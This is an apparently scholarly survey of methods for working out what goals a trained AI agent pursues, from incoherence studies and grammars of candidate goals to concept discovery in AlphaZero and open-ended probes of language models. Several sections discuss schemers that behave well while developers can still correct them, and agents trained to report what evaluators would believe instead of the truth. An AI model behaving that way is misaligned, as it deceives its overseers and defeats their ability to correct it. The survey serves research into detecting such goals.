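They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which are now well behind the leading systems. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On all of these, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, they split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, and split the attempts at each programming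 problem by number of actions. The longer halves were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were equally or less consistent, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for, though they add that coherent pursuit of a badly chosen training objective would remain a problem.

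The formula for the programming problems shows why critics doubt this conclusion. If a model passes a certain test in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Its error-incoherence on the test is therefore $p$. A model that passes 27 times out of 30 gets 0.9, while one that always fails gets 0. A score of 0 is meant to resemble a wrong goal, but the model may just be unable to write the code. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that bias from lack of ability differs from bias from propensity, and that the paper switches between its technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. In reply, the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.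 They revised their blog post but stood by the main findings.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the greater variation in the longer halves. There may be short plausible arguments for only one or two of a question's answer choices, but long ones for all of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

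RobertM also complained that the paper rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. One of the researchers answered that a schemer would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts on its real goal, but one that is still waiting to act on it would answer the science questions correctly, and its remaining errors would not reveal its plans. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a known right answer, which limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

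So their results don't establish that advanced agents will lack goals, but "no coherent goal" still belongs on a candidate list. Including it is risky because an agent with an unlisted goal can look random, as the lamp-seeking agent did in the 20 corridor trials. Repeating the same trial, as Hägele and colleagues did, helps separate the two cases. If the investigators left the door and the lamp where they were and ran the same trial 30 times, a lamp-seeker with a 10 percent error rate would go the same way about 27 times, while an agent moving at random would go each way about 15 times. The investigators could see this difference without having thought of the lamp. The test can't distinguish a goal from a habit, since an agent that always steps left would also be consistent.

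When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest, so it doesn't show that the model is as inconsistent on other questions. On this question, neither the hypothesis that the model wants to stay on nor the hypothesis that it accepts being disconnected would have predicted its next answer.

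### Why start from theory at all

Some dangerous goals might not show in an agent's behavior until it was too late to correct them. A schemer, for example, deliberately behaves well while developers can still change it. Investigators who waited for surprising behavior before listing new candidates would leave the schemer out, and so give it a prior of zero, for as long as its deception worked. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that nobody had an example of scheming arising naturally. Theorists named the possibility anyway, which gave other researchers something to test.

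A good definition also suggests an experiment. Carlsmith describes an episode in which a model has credible evidence that harmful behavior will earn reward. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should then behave harmfully, because it cares about nothing beyond the episode, while a schemer has a reason to keep behaving well. Both behave well in ordinary training runs, so investigators who had seen only those runs would be unlikely to think of this experiment without the two classes in mind.

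The drawback is that theorists choose goals partly for how dangerous they would be. Carlsmith concentrates on schemers because he considers them the most frightening class. He estimates a chance of about 25 percent that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer if used to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its situation. This is a personal judgment about models that did not exist at the time, so investigators studying a particular agent shouldn't simply adopt it as their prior.

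## Goals built on concepts humans lack

Investigators can state every candidate goal so far in ordinary words, such as "lamp", "reward" or "power". But an agent's goal might depend on a concept that no human language has a word for, and a list of such candidates would omit that goal however long the list was. The corridor agent, for example, goes to whichever end has a combination of brightness and texture that has no name.

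### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" for a puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Suppose the date is the end of this century. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds dug up in 2101 will be blue.

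Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the words one starts with. Something is "bleen" if somebody examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention a date. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning words that people have often used in past predictions.

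That solution depends on the history of human speech. The corridor agent has none of this history, though a language model gets some of it from its training text. If the lamp has had the right brightness and texture in every trial, "go to the lamp" and the agent's real goal fit the trials equally well, just as green and grue fit the same past observations.

Investigators who give simpler candidates higher priors may make this worse, because they judge simplicity in their own vocabulary. The nameless combination might take a paragraph to describe but be a single quantity inside the network. (Computer-generated lists have the same problem, since somebody chooses the basic terms.)

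### Matching two models of the world

An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model of the world contains. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology and stop being well defined when the agent adopts a better one. Suppose a Victorian cattle breeder believed in Darwin's gemmules and wanted to preserve those of his best bull. On learning genetics, he might decide to preserve the bull's genes or its appearance, or give up, and his original goal doesn't determine which. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises. They are a difficulty for investigators too, because a correct description of an agent's goal may become wrong as the agent learns more.

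Investigators also have to translate between the agent's ontology and their own. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu discussed this problem, which they called ontology mismatch, in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't observe. If developers could do that, they could ask an agent what it wants. But if nothing in the agent's model of the world corresponds to a lamp, it is unclear what an honest answer to "are you going to the lamp?" would be.

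Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training can fail to produce an honest agent even without a mismatch. In one example, an agent labels code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer grades the labels. Suppose 5 percent of the training examples contain a kind of bug that the engineer always misses and the agent always spots. An agent that reports its own opinion scores 95 percent, and one that predicts the engineer's opinion scores 100 percent. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

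If the training examples contain no such bugs, both agents get perfect scores. The second theorem covers this case. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof resembles the corridor argument. An agent that wants to match the evaluator everywhere would perform perfectly in training, so an indifferent method could have produced it.

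The second theorem therefore depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training reaches some networks much more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. It also doesn't cover methods that reward an agent for what happens inside its network. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question is about the value of some variable, that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, and that the agent and its developers share the same variables. The last assumption excludes ontology mismatch, and they suspect that without it honesty may be hard even to define. So even when an agent and its questioner share every concept, the agent's account of its goal may be just what the questioner would believe.

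### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provided early evidence that networks use patterns people don't. Researchers already knew that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a photo. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such changes merely exploit flaws in the network. They altered photos slightly so that an existing network assigned each one a randomly chosen label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then changed the photo's official label to match. To a person, the photos looked the same as before and most of the labels were wrong.

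A new network trained only on these invisibly altered, relabeled photos classified ordinary photos correctly about 63 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten categories. Only the alterations linked the training photos to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that real cats and dogs also have. Someone looking through the training photos for cues correlated with the labels could not have listed these patterns. The networks were classifiers and had no goals, but an agent that learned to find cats by such a pattern might pursue the pattern wherever it appeared.

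### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a network's unfamiliar concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for new ones as follows:

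1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagree about the best move. This favors ideas that it learned late in training.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with inferior lines it considered. Look for a direction, using as few of the network's units as possible, in which activity is higher throughout the preferred line.
3. Teach an earlier version of AlphaZero with positions that exemplify the concept. Drop the concept if this doesn't help it with new positions of the same kind.
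4. Drop the concept if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games don't account for it better than patterns from grandmasters' games do.

Step 3 removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, and step 4 removed 27.1 percent of the rest, so fewer than 2 percent survived.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

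| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but these gains and losses imply one of roughly 0.3 or more across concepts. Even so, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

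The grandmasters' improvement may not come from learning the specific concepts, though. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may just have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They had controlled for something similar in step 3, where earlier versions of AlphaZero improved much less when taught with random positions from its games. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group, and they call its result a proof of concept.

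In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to put such ideas into words without oversimplifying them. They acknowledge that what two puzzles for the same concept have in common may not be obvious, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

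The study is more informative about means than about goals. AlphaZero's goal was to win, which anyone could have listed, and the unfamiliar concepts concerned how to win. Still, agents sometimes come to pursue a means for its own sake, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did when it collected more keys than it could use. The study's method would also miss any concept that neither a weaker network nor a world champion could learn.

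### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts, which they think would reduce a bias toward seeing human concepts in networks. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

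Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, so that a request containing the word produces one kind of response and not another. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own responses, then trained a word on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma gave effusive ones, which it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it tended to refuse, and its responses averaged 3.2.

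Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's normal behavior and the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant and put its answer into the prompt in place of the word. Its longer descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap, but its first suggested synonym closed only 25 percent.

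One of Gemma's synonyms for a word it had learned to associate with single-sentence answers was the strange choice "lack". When Gemma was asked for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. If a model described its goal with a word it used in this private way, investigators would probably list the wrong candidate goal.

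The experiment shows that people can teach a model a word and often get a useful definition back. Because people chose all seven concepts, it doesn't show that they can learn a concept that only the model has. Training a word for Gemma's idea of a good answer came closer to testing this, but it was only a small demonstration. As with grue, the examples used to train a word can also fit more than one meaning. If the agent in the corridor were a language model, investigators could train a word on the ends it chose and rejected. But if the lamp had been at the chosen end every time, the examples would not show whether the word meant "lamp".

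### The case for shared concepts

Other researchers expect capable learners to end up with similar concepts because they learn about the same world. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, calls one version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, some summaries of the world help predict many other things, and humans, networks and other learners will all tend to find them. A network would then probably learn "lamp", since knowing that something is a lamp helps predict much else about it, and would be unlikely to learn an arbitrary mixture.

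In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that more capable networks represent the same data in more similar ways, even if one learned from images and another from text. One way to measure this similarity is to take an item, such as a photo of a lamp or its caption, find the items closest to it in each network, and count how many are the same. Another is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities between items in each network.

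Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so larger networks are more likely to score high by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores chance would produce. The trend toward greater similarity in larger networks then largely disappeared from CKA and other global measures, but remained in the comparison of nearest neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the global trend, so it is still unclear whether larger networks are more similar by global measures.

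*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what networks converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more skeptical. It reports that untrained language models with random weights were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and attributes much of the similarity to the networks' shared design. These scores are subject to the same doubts about CKA, but they show that a high score alone is not evidence of shared concepts.

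Networks may also agree because they learned from similar text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped related concepts together, but only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms. That result fits shared statistics about which words occur together better than shared meanings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence doesn't show that networks have recovered the structure of reality, since they could have learned the same spurious correlation. For example, two networks that had seen emeralds only from this century could agree perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show whether their concept was green or grue.

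These comparisons are mostly between networks, but an investigator needs to know whether networks share concepts with people. AlphaZero is a better test because it didn't learn from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its internal activity, although its training didn't reward playing like a person. So AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players and apparently has others that they lack. The proportions are unknown because Schut and colleagues deliberately searched for new concepts. There is also little evidence about concepts that matter for action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have largely not explored it in models that predict the effects of actions.

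### Lists in ordinary language

If Wentworth is right, a list written in ordinary language can contain the true goal, or something very close to it. Any goal missing from the list would be one, like the lamp, that the investigators could have named if they had thought of it. A longer list and more contributors would help.

If Hewitt and colleagues are right, some goals will be missing from any list written in existing words. They concede that a long enough description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, as it does for grue, but nobody is likely to write one for a concept they don't have. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman, though a machine can surpass people by calculating faster with familiar concepts. To cover goals that existing words miss, investigators could add candidates that they can point to but not describe,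 such as "whatever this set of examples has in common" or a direction in the network's activity.

Otherwise, investigators will probably describe the goal with the nearest ordinary word. Suppose "go to the lamp" matches the agent's real goal in 98 percent of situations. Then 20 randomly chosen trials have a $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 percent, chance of including no mismatch, and investigators would need about 150 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Even then, they might dismiss it as one of the mistakes they already expect the agent to make in 10 percent of trials.

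## Generating candidates from a grammar of goals

Investigators can have a program generate candidate goals from a grammar, which consists of a few basic conditions, called primitives, and rules for combining them. The investigators choose both the primitives and the rules. Searching a grammar for an expression that explains a set of examples is a form of program induction.

### Three conditions and two connectives

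Suppose the corridor investigators choose three primitives: "at the door", "at the right end" and "episode is short". They can join any two expressions with "and" or "or". For each expression, making it true is a candidate goal.

If there are $n$ expressions so far, they form $n^2$ ordered pairs, and either of two connectives can join each pair. Adding a level of nesting therefore gives $3 + 2n^2$ expressions in total, including the three primitives.

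| Levels of nesting | Expressions | Different meanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 21 | 9 |
| 2 | 885 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,566,453 | 18 |

Nearly all of the expressions are duplicates. "At the door and at the right end" means the same as "at the right end and at the door", and "at the door or at the door" means "at the door". "And" and "or" can make only 18 meanings out of three conditions. The last of these to appear, "at least two of the three conditions hold", needs three levels of nesting, so further levels add no new meanings.

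None of the 1,566,453 expressions refers to the lamp. Adding "at the lamp" as a fourth primitive would raise the number of possible meanings from 18 to 166, a larger increase than any amount of nesting would produce.

### From expressions to probabilities

To infer a goal this way, investigators need four things:

1. **A grammar**, such as the one above.
2. **A prior that falls with length.** Imagine a program that writes expressions at random. It writes each primitive with probability 1/4. With probability 1/8 each, it writes "and" or "or" and then two more expressions to go on either side. An expression with $k$ primitives has $k-1$ connectives, so its prior is $(1/4)^k (1/8)^{k-1}$. That is 1/4 for "at the door" and 1/128 for "at the door or at the right end".
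3. **A likelihood.** As before, the investigators assume that an agent acts on its goal 90 percent of the time. If both ends satisfy the goal equally well, or neither does, they assume it picks one at random.
4. **A search.** If the grammar is small, a program can multiply prior by likelihood for every expression. If it is large, the program can use Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with one expression, rewrites a random part of it, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. It sometimes keeps a version that scores lower, which stops it from getting stuck. In the long run it visits each expression in proportion to its posterior probability.

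The 20 trials with the lamp-seeking agent show what this adds. Suppose the agent started each trial in the middle of the corridor and the trial ended when it reached either end.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of the 20 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the door | 1/4 | $3.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| At the right end | 1/4 | $3.9 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| At the door or at the right end | 1/128 | $5.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
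| Episode is short | 1/4 | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Both ends are equally far from the middle, so an agent that wants a short episode has no reason to prefer either, and the likelihood is $0.5^{20}$. Expressions that a quick walk to either end would satisfy get about 99.9 percent of the posterior probability over the whole grammar, and "episode is short" is the simplest of them. The investigators were 98.8 percent sure of the door when they had two candidates, and the grammar makes them even surer of a different wrong answer, which is favored because it predicts so little. They could refute it by starting the agent next to one end, since the agent would still walk the length of the corridor to reach a lamp at the other end. But then no goal in the grammar would fit the agent's behavior.

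### Games that people made up

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) built a much larger grammar from goals that people invented. Participants explored a virtual child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects, then made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers kept 98 games and translated each by hand into a program that reads a record of a player's actions and returns a score. They started with an existing language for planning problems and extended it whenever a participant described something it couldn't express. They left out two games because of their complexity.

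The games contained 126 different structures, such as "nobody is holding the object and it is moving", if we ignore which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses. Half of the structures appeared only once, and these made up about 12 percent of uses. A rule of thumb from I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses the share of one-off items to estimate the chance that the next item will be new, so roughly one in eight structures used in further games would be new. A list copied from the 98 games would miss those structures, but the grammar could produce any that its primitives can express.

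Random sampling from the grammar produced poor games, so Davidson and colleagues trained a function to score how human-like a program is, using 89 of its features. They adjusted the function's weights until the human games scored higher than 100,352 corrupted copies, made by replacing part of a program with a random piece from the grammar. An evolutionary search then repeatedly altered programs and kept the highest-scoring one in each of 2,000 categories, defined, for example, by how many kinds of ball-throwing a game involved. The human games fell into only 47 of these categories.

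One hundred people rated a selection of games. The program's games did not differ significantly from human games in the same categories on any of seven questions, including how fun and how human-like they were. Raters agreed with each other fairly little, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good. Generated games from categories without a human example did significantly worse on four questions, even though the researchers had excluded the ten with the lowest scores.

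Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as a prior for inferring people's goals from their behavior. This seems sensible for people, but the scoring function might harm a study of a trained agent. Some of its features measure physical common sense by checking whether any participant ever did what a game requires. No participant proposed throwing the laptop, but an agent might learn to throw it if that earned a reward. A prior based on human goals would rank the strangest goals last, although those are the ones investigators most need help thinking of.

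### Tasks learned from demonstrations

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem earlier because they wanted robots to infer tasks by watching people do them. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) wrote tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Each task combined conditions that must always hold, things that must eventually happen, and things that must happen in a certain order. They put a prior over these formulas and searched them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their main likelihood doubled for every clause that a demonstration satisfied, because a demonstration is less likely to satisfy a stricter rule by accident.

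They tested the method on 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with up to eight pieces. The correct rules were to keep clear of the centerpiece, put out the pieces the meal required, and place the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. With one of the priors, the most probable formula also required placing the fork before the spoon, which the demonstrators had happened to do in 67 of the 71 cases. Eight pieces allow 56 rules of the form "this before that", so it isn't surprising that one of them matched a habit. A person writing a list of candidate rules would probably have left out the fork rule, but the program considered it automatically and was misled, like someone who had seen the door only at the right end.

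A grammar's rules of combination can exclude the true goal just as its primitives can. The simplest of Shah and colleagues' priors allowed only tasks whose steps all came in one fixed order. In one test, the agent had to visit three points in order and two others at any time. No formula under that prior could express this task. The researchers knew the true goal and didn't use that prior for the test, but investigators studying an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know the true goal. The method also assumed that somebody had supplied all the relevant conditions, such as "the fork is in its place".

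Others made the search more efficient. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the time needed to compute a task's posterior probability, which had grown exponentially with the length of the demonstrations. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can search infinitely many possible tasks and can identify one from one or two demonstrations.

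Another way to write goals that depend on the order of events is a reward machine, a small program with a few internal states. Each event can change the state and produce a reward. For the goal "touch the lamp, then reach the door", the machine would start in one state, switch to a second when the agent touches the lamp, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent then reaches the door. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) describes a way to infer such machines from an agent's behavior without seeing the rewards or the internal states. But *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that several machines can give the same rewards for every sequence of events the environment allows and different rewards for other sequences. For example, if the agent couldn't reach the door without touching the lamp, the machine above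 would give the same rewards as one for "reach the door".

### Language models that write the candidates

Investigators can also ask a language model for candidate goals instead of searching a grammar. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies how people come up with such candidates. It notes that models of how people infer goals usually assume a small fixed set of goals and don't explain how anyone thinks of them. In the experiment, people watched somebody stack lettered blocks and guessed the intended word, which could be any of 145 to 807 words depending on the blocks. The paper's model generates words that would complete a partial stack, then drops those that would make the person's moves irrational.

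They also varied how the model made its guesses. When it kept two guesses at a time, it gave the true word an average probability of 16.3 percent if it completed the stack just built and 11.5 percent if it completed a random stack. With 50 guesses, the figures were 17.6 and 16.0 percent, so more guesses nearly made up for using random stacks. However, even the guesses from random stacks were ordinary English words, and the true answer was too.

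ROTE, the method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has a language model read a record of an agent's behavior and write many short Python programs that might produce it. Much as in the corridor, ROTE gives shorter programs a higher prior and assumes a small error rate. It can also replace badly fitting programs with new ones. In a grid world with ten kinds of scripted agent, ROTE predicted the agents' next moves about as well as people did and better than three other methods. Its programs also predicted an agent's moves on a new map better than the other methods did, though less accurately than on the first map.

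ROTE's programs describe what an agent does, so they may capture a habit as well as a goal. When people acted out the ten scripts, ROTE predicted some repetitive ones better than human observers did, but the observers were much better at predicting goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues used a small language model from 2024 and suggest a more powerful one might close this gap.

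*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm et al., 2025) instead has a language model write reward programs, which is closer to writing candidate goals. The model sees successful and random behavior and writes programs meant to score the successful behavior higher. *GRACE* then repeatedly shows the model a program's mistakes and keeps the best revisions. In 20 simple maze tasks, eight successful examples per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated successful from random behavior.

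A perfect score didn't guarantee that the program had captured the task. Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on the programs and compared them with agents trained on the true rewards. The two groups did about equally well on most of the tasks they report in detail. On a new task, opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the true reward. The inferred reward may have been correct but hard to learn from, a problem the researchers found in another task. It may also have been wrong in situations the examples didn't cover, as "go right" would be in the corridor.

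*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes two complementary ways to explain a wrong answer to a puzzle. In the first, a language model edits the correct program until it produces the wrong answer, and the researchers run the edited program to check that it does. In the second, they use a computer to list every possible single edit of certain kinds. Applied to goals, the language model could suggest candidates many steps away from the intended goal, while the exhaustive list would ensure that no near one is overlooked.

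### Compared with a written list

A grammar's main advantage is that it covers every combination of its primitives up to some length, including ones people wouldn't bother to write down. One of the agents described earlier went to the lamp when it was lit and to the right end when it was dark. A grammar with the primitives "lamp is lit", "at the lamp" and "at the right end", and a rule for "if", would include that goal among its shorter expressions.

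The problem of unconceived alternatives then lies in the choice of primitives, as it did with BACON, a program that found laws in columns of data a person had chosen. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that write reward programs. If the available variables leave out something important about the task, a program can be precise and still be wrong about what people wanted.

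This is some improvement on a written list, because a short set of primitives is easier to check. Anybody could compare "at the door", "at the right end" and "episode is short" with an inventory of the corridor and notice that the lamp is missing. Language models make that check harder, because nobody can list what a model would never suggest. Jha and colleagues chose Python because it can express any computation, so no goal is excluded in principle, but the goals the model proposes depend on its training text. It would readily suggest "go to the lamp" but probably not a mixture of brightness and texture that has no name.

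### The cost of new primitives

One proposal is to start with very basic primitives, from which a program could build concepts like "lamp". Suppose the investigators replace their three primitives with 100 brightness readings from the agent's camera, and that it takes ten readings, joined by nine connectives, to recognize a lamp. If the 100 readings share the probability that the three primitives had, each has a prior of 0.0075, and the lamp expression has a prior of

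$$0.0075^{10} \times 0.125^{9} \approx 2^{-98}$$

Enough evidence could overcome even this. Each trial in which the agent goes to the lamp favors the lamp hypothesis over a coin toss by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so after about 107 such trials the lamp hypothesis would be as probable as a single hypothesis that treats each choice as a coin toss.

Finding the expression is much harder. Even if the placement of the parentheses is fixed, there are $100^{10} \times 2^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{22}$, expressions with ten readings. A computer that checked a billion a second would take more than a million years. A search that improved an expression step by step would help only if part of the lamp expression predicted the agent's choices better than chance on its own.

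Another proposal is to let the program name useful combinations as it goes. *DreamCoder* (2020) does this by alternating between solving problems and looking for pieces that its solutions have in common, which it adds to its library as new primitives. Before learning, it solved 3.7 percent of a set of text-editing problems within ten minutes, and afterwards it solved 79.6 percent. It adds a primitive only if that reduces the total length of everything it has written, which *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) expresses as

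$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library})$$

Here $L$ is length, which one can measure in bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior. The lamp expression is 98 bits long, and a single primitive is about 7. If only one agent's goal involves the lamp, writing the expression out takes 98 bits, while defining "lamp" and then using it takes 98 + 7 = 105, so the definition isn't worth adding. If two agents' goals involve the lamp, writing the expression out twice takes 196 bits, while defining "lamp" and using it twice takes 98 + 7 + 7 = 112, so the definition saves 84 bits. This method would therefore help investigators who had already found several lamp-seekers but not those studying the first one.

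The new primitives are also only abbreviations of old ones. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that finds shared pieces 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, but it still builds every new primitive out of the original ones. No combination of "at the door", "at the right end" and "episode is short" means "at the lamp", so a faster program still couldn't express that goal.

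Investigators need a source outside the grammar to get a new primitive. Davidson and colleagues had participants describe their games in words, so the researchers could see when the grammar could not express a game. An agent that walks to a lamp gives no such description. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gets new primitives from camera images of somebody performing a task. It groups similar images and treats each group as a subgoal that nobody has to name. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to search for both what to measure in a simulator and how to assign rewards. The method is meant for designing rewards, but a similar search could suggest new things to measure when inferring a goal.

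Grouping images could turn a nameless combination of brightness and texture into a primitive. But people still limit what the program can detect, because they choose where the camera points and which features the software extracts from each image, and the groups depend on both. For example, if the camera points only at the door, the images will leave out the lamp.

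## Finding unanticipated goals by open-ended study of behavior

Investigators can also list possible goals after observing the agent's behavior. They record what it does in many situations, look for anything that stands out, and then ask what goal might explain it. In the corridor, they might scatter odd objects around, notice that the agent keeps ending up beside the lamp, and add "go to the lamp" to their list. They also need something to compare the behavior with, because a pattern stands out only by contrast.

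### Giving a model almost nothing to respond to

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, prompted 16 language models from four families with 36 short openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark. They left out the hidden markers that normally show a chat model where a user's message begins, because with them the models often just asked what the user wanted. Another language model labeled the 256,000 resulting texts by topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama models most often wrote literature (9.1 percent). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6 percent of texts, compared with less than 0.05 percent for GPT-OSS.

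These differences probably reflect training data more than goals. Kwon and Zou suspect, for example, that Qwen models often write multiple-choice questions because their training data included many exams. Also, users normally interact with the Assistant with the markers in place, so a habit that shows up without them may never appear in ordinary use.

Researchers can also leave two copies of a model to talk to each other. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that Anthropic published with the model in 2025, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in such conversations, meaning a state they tend to settle into from many starting points. After enough turns, the two copies exchange thanks and blessings and describe silence and stillness. In Bowman and Fish's interview *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer compares the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. The forum post *‘Spiritual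 bliss’ attractor state* reports that about 100 percent of open-ended conversations between two copies end this way.

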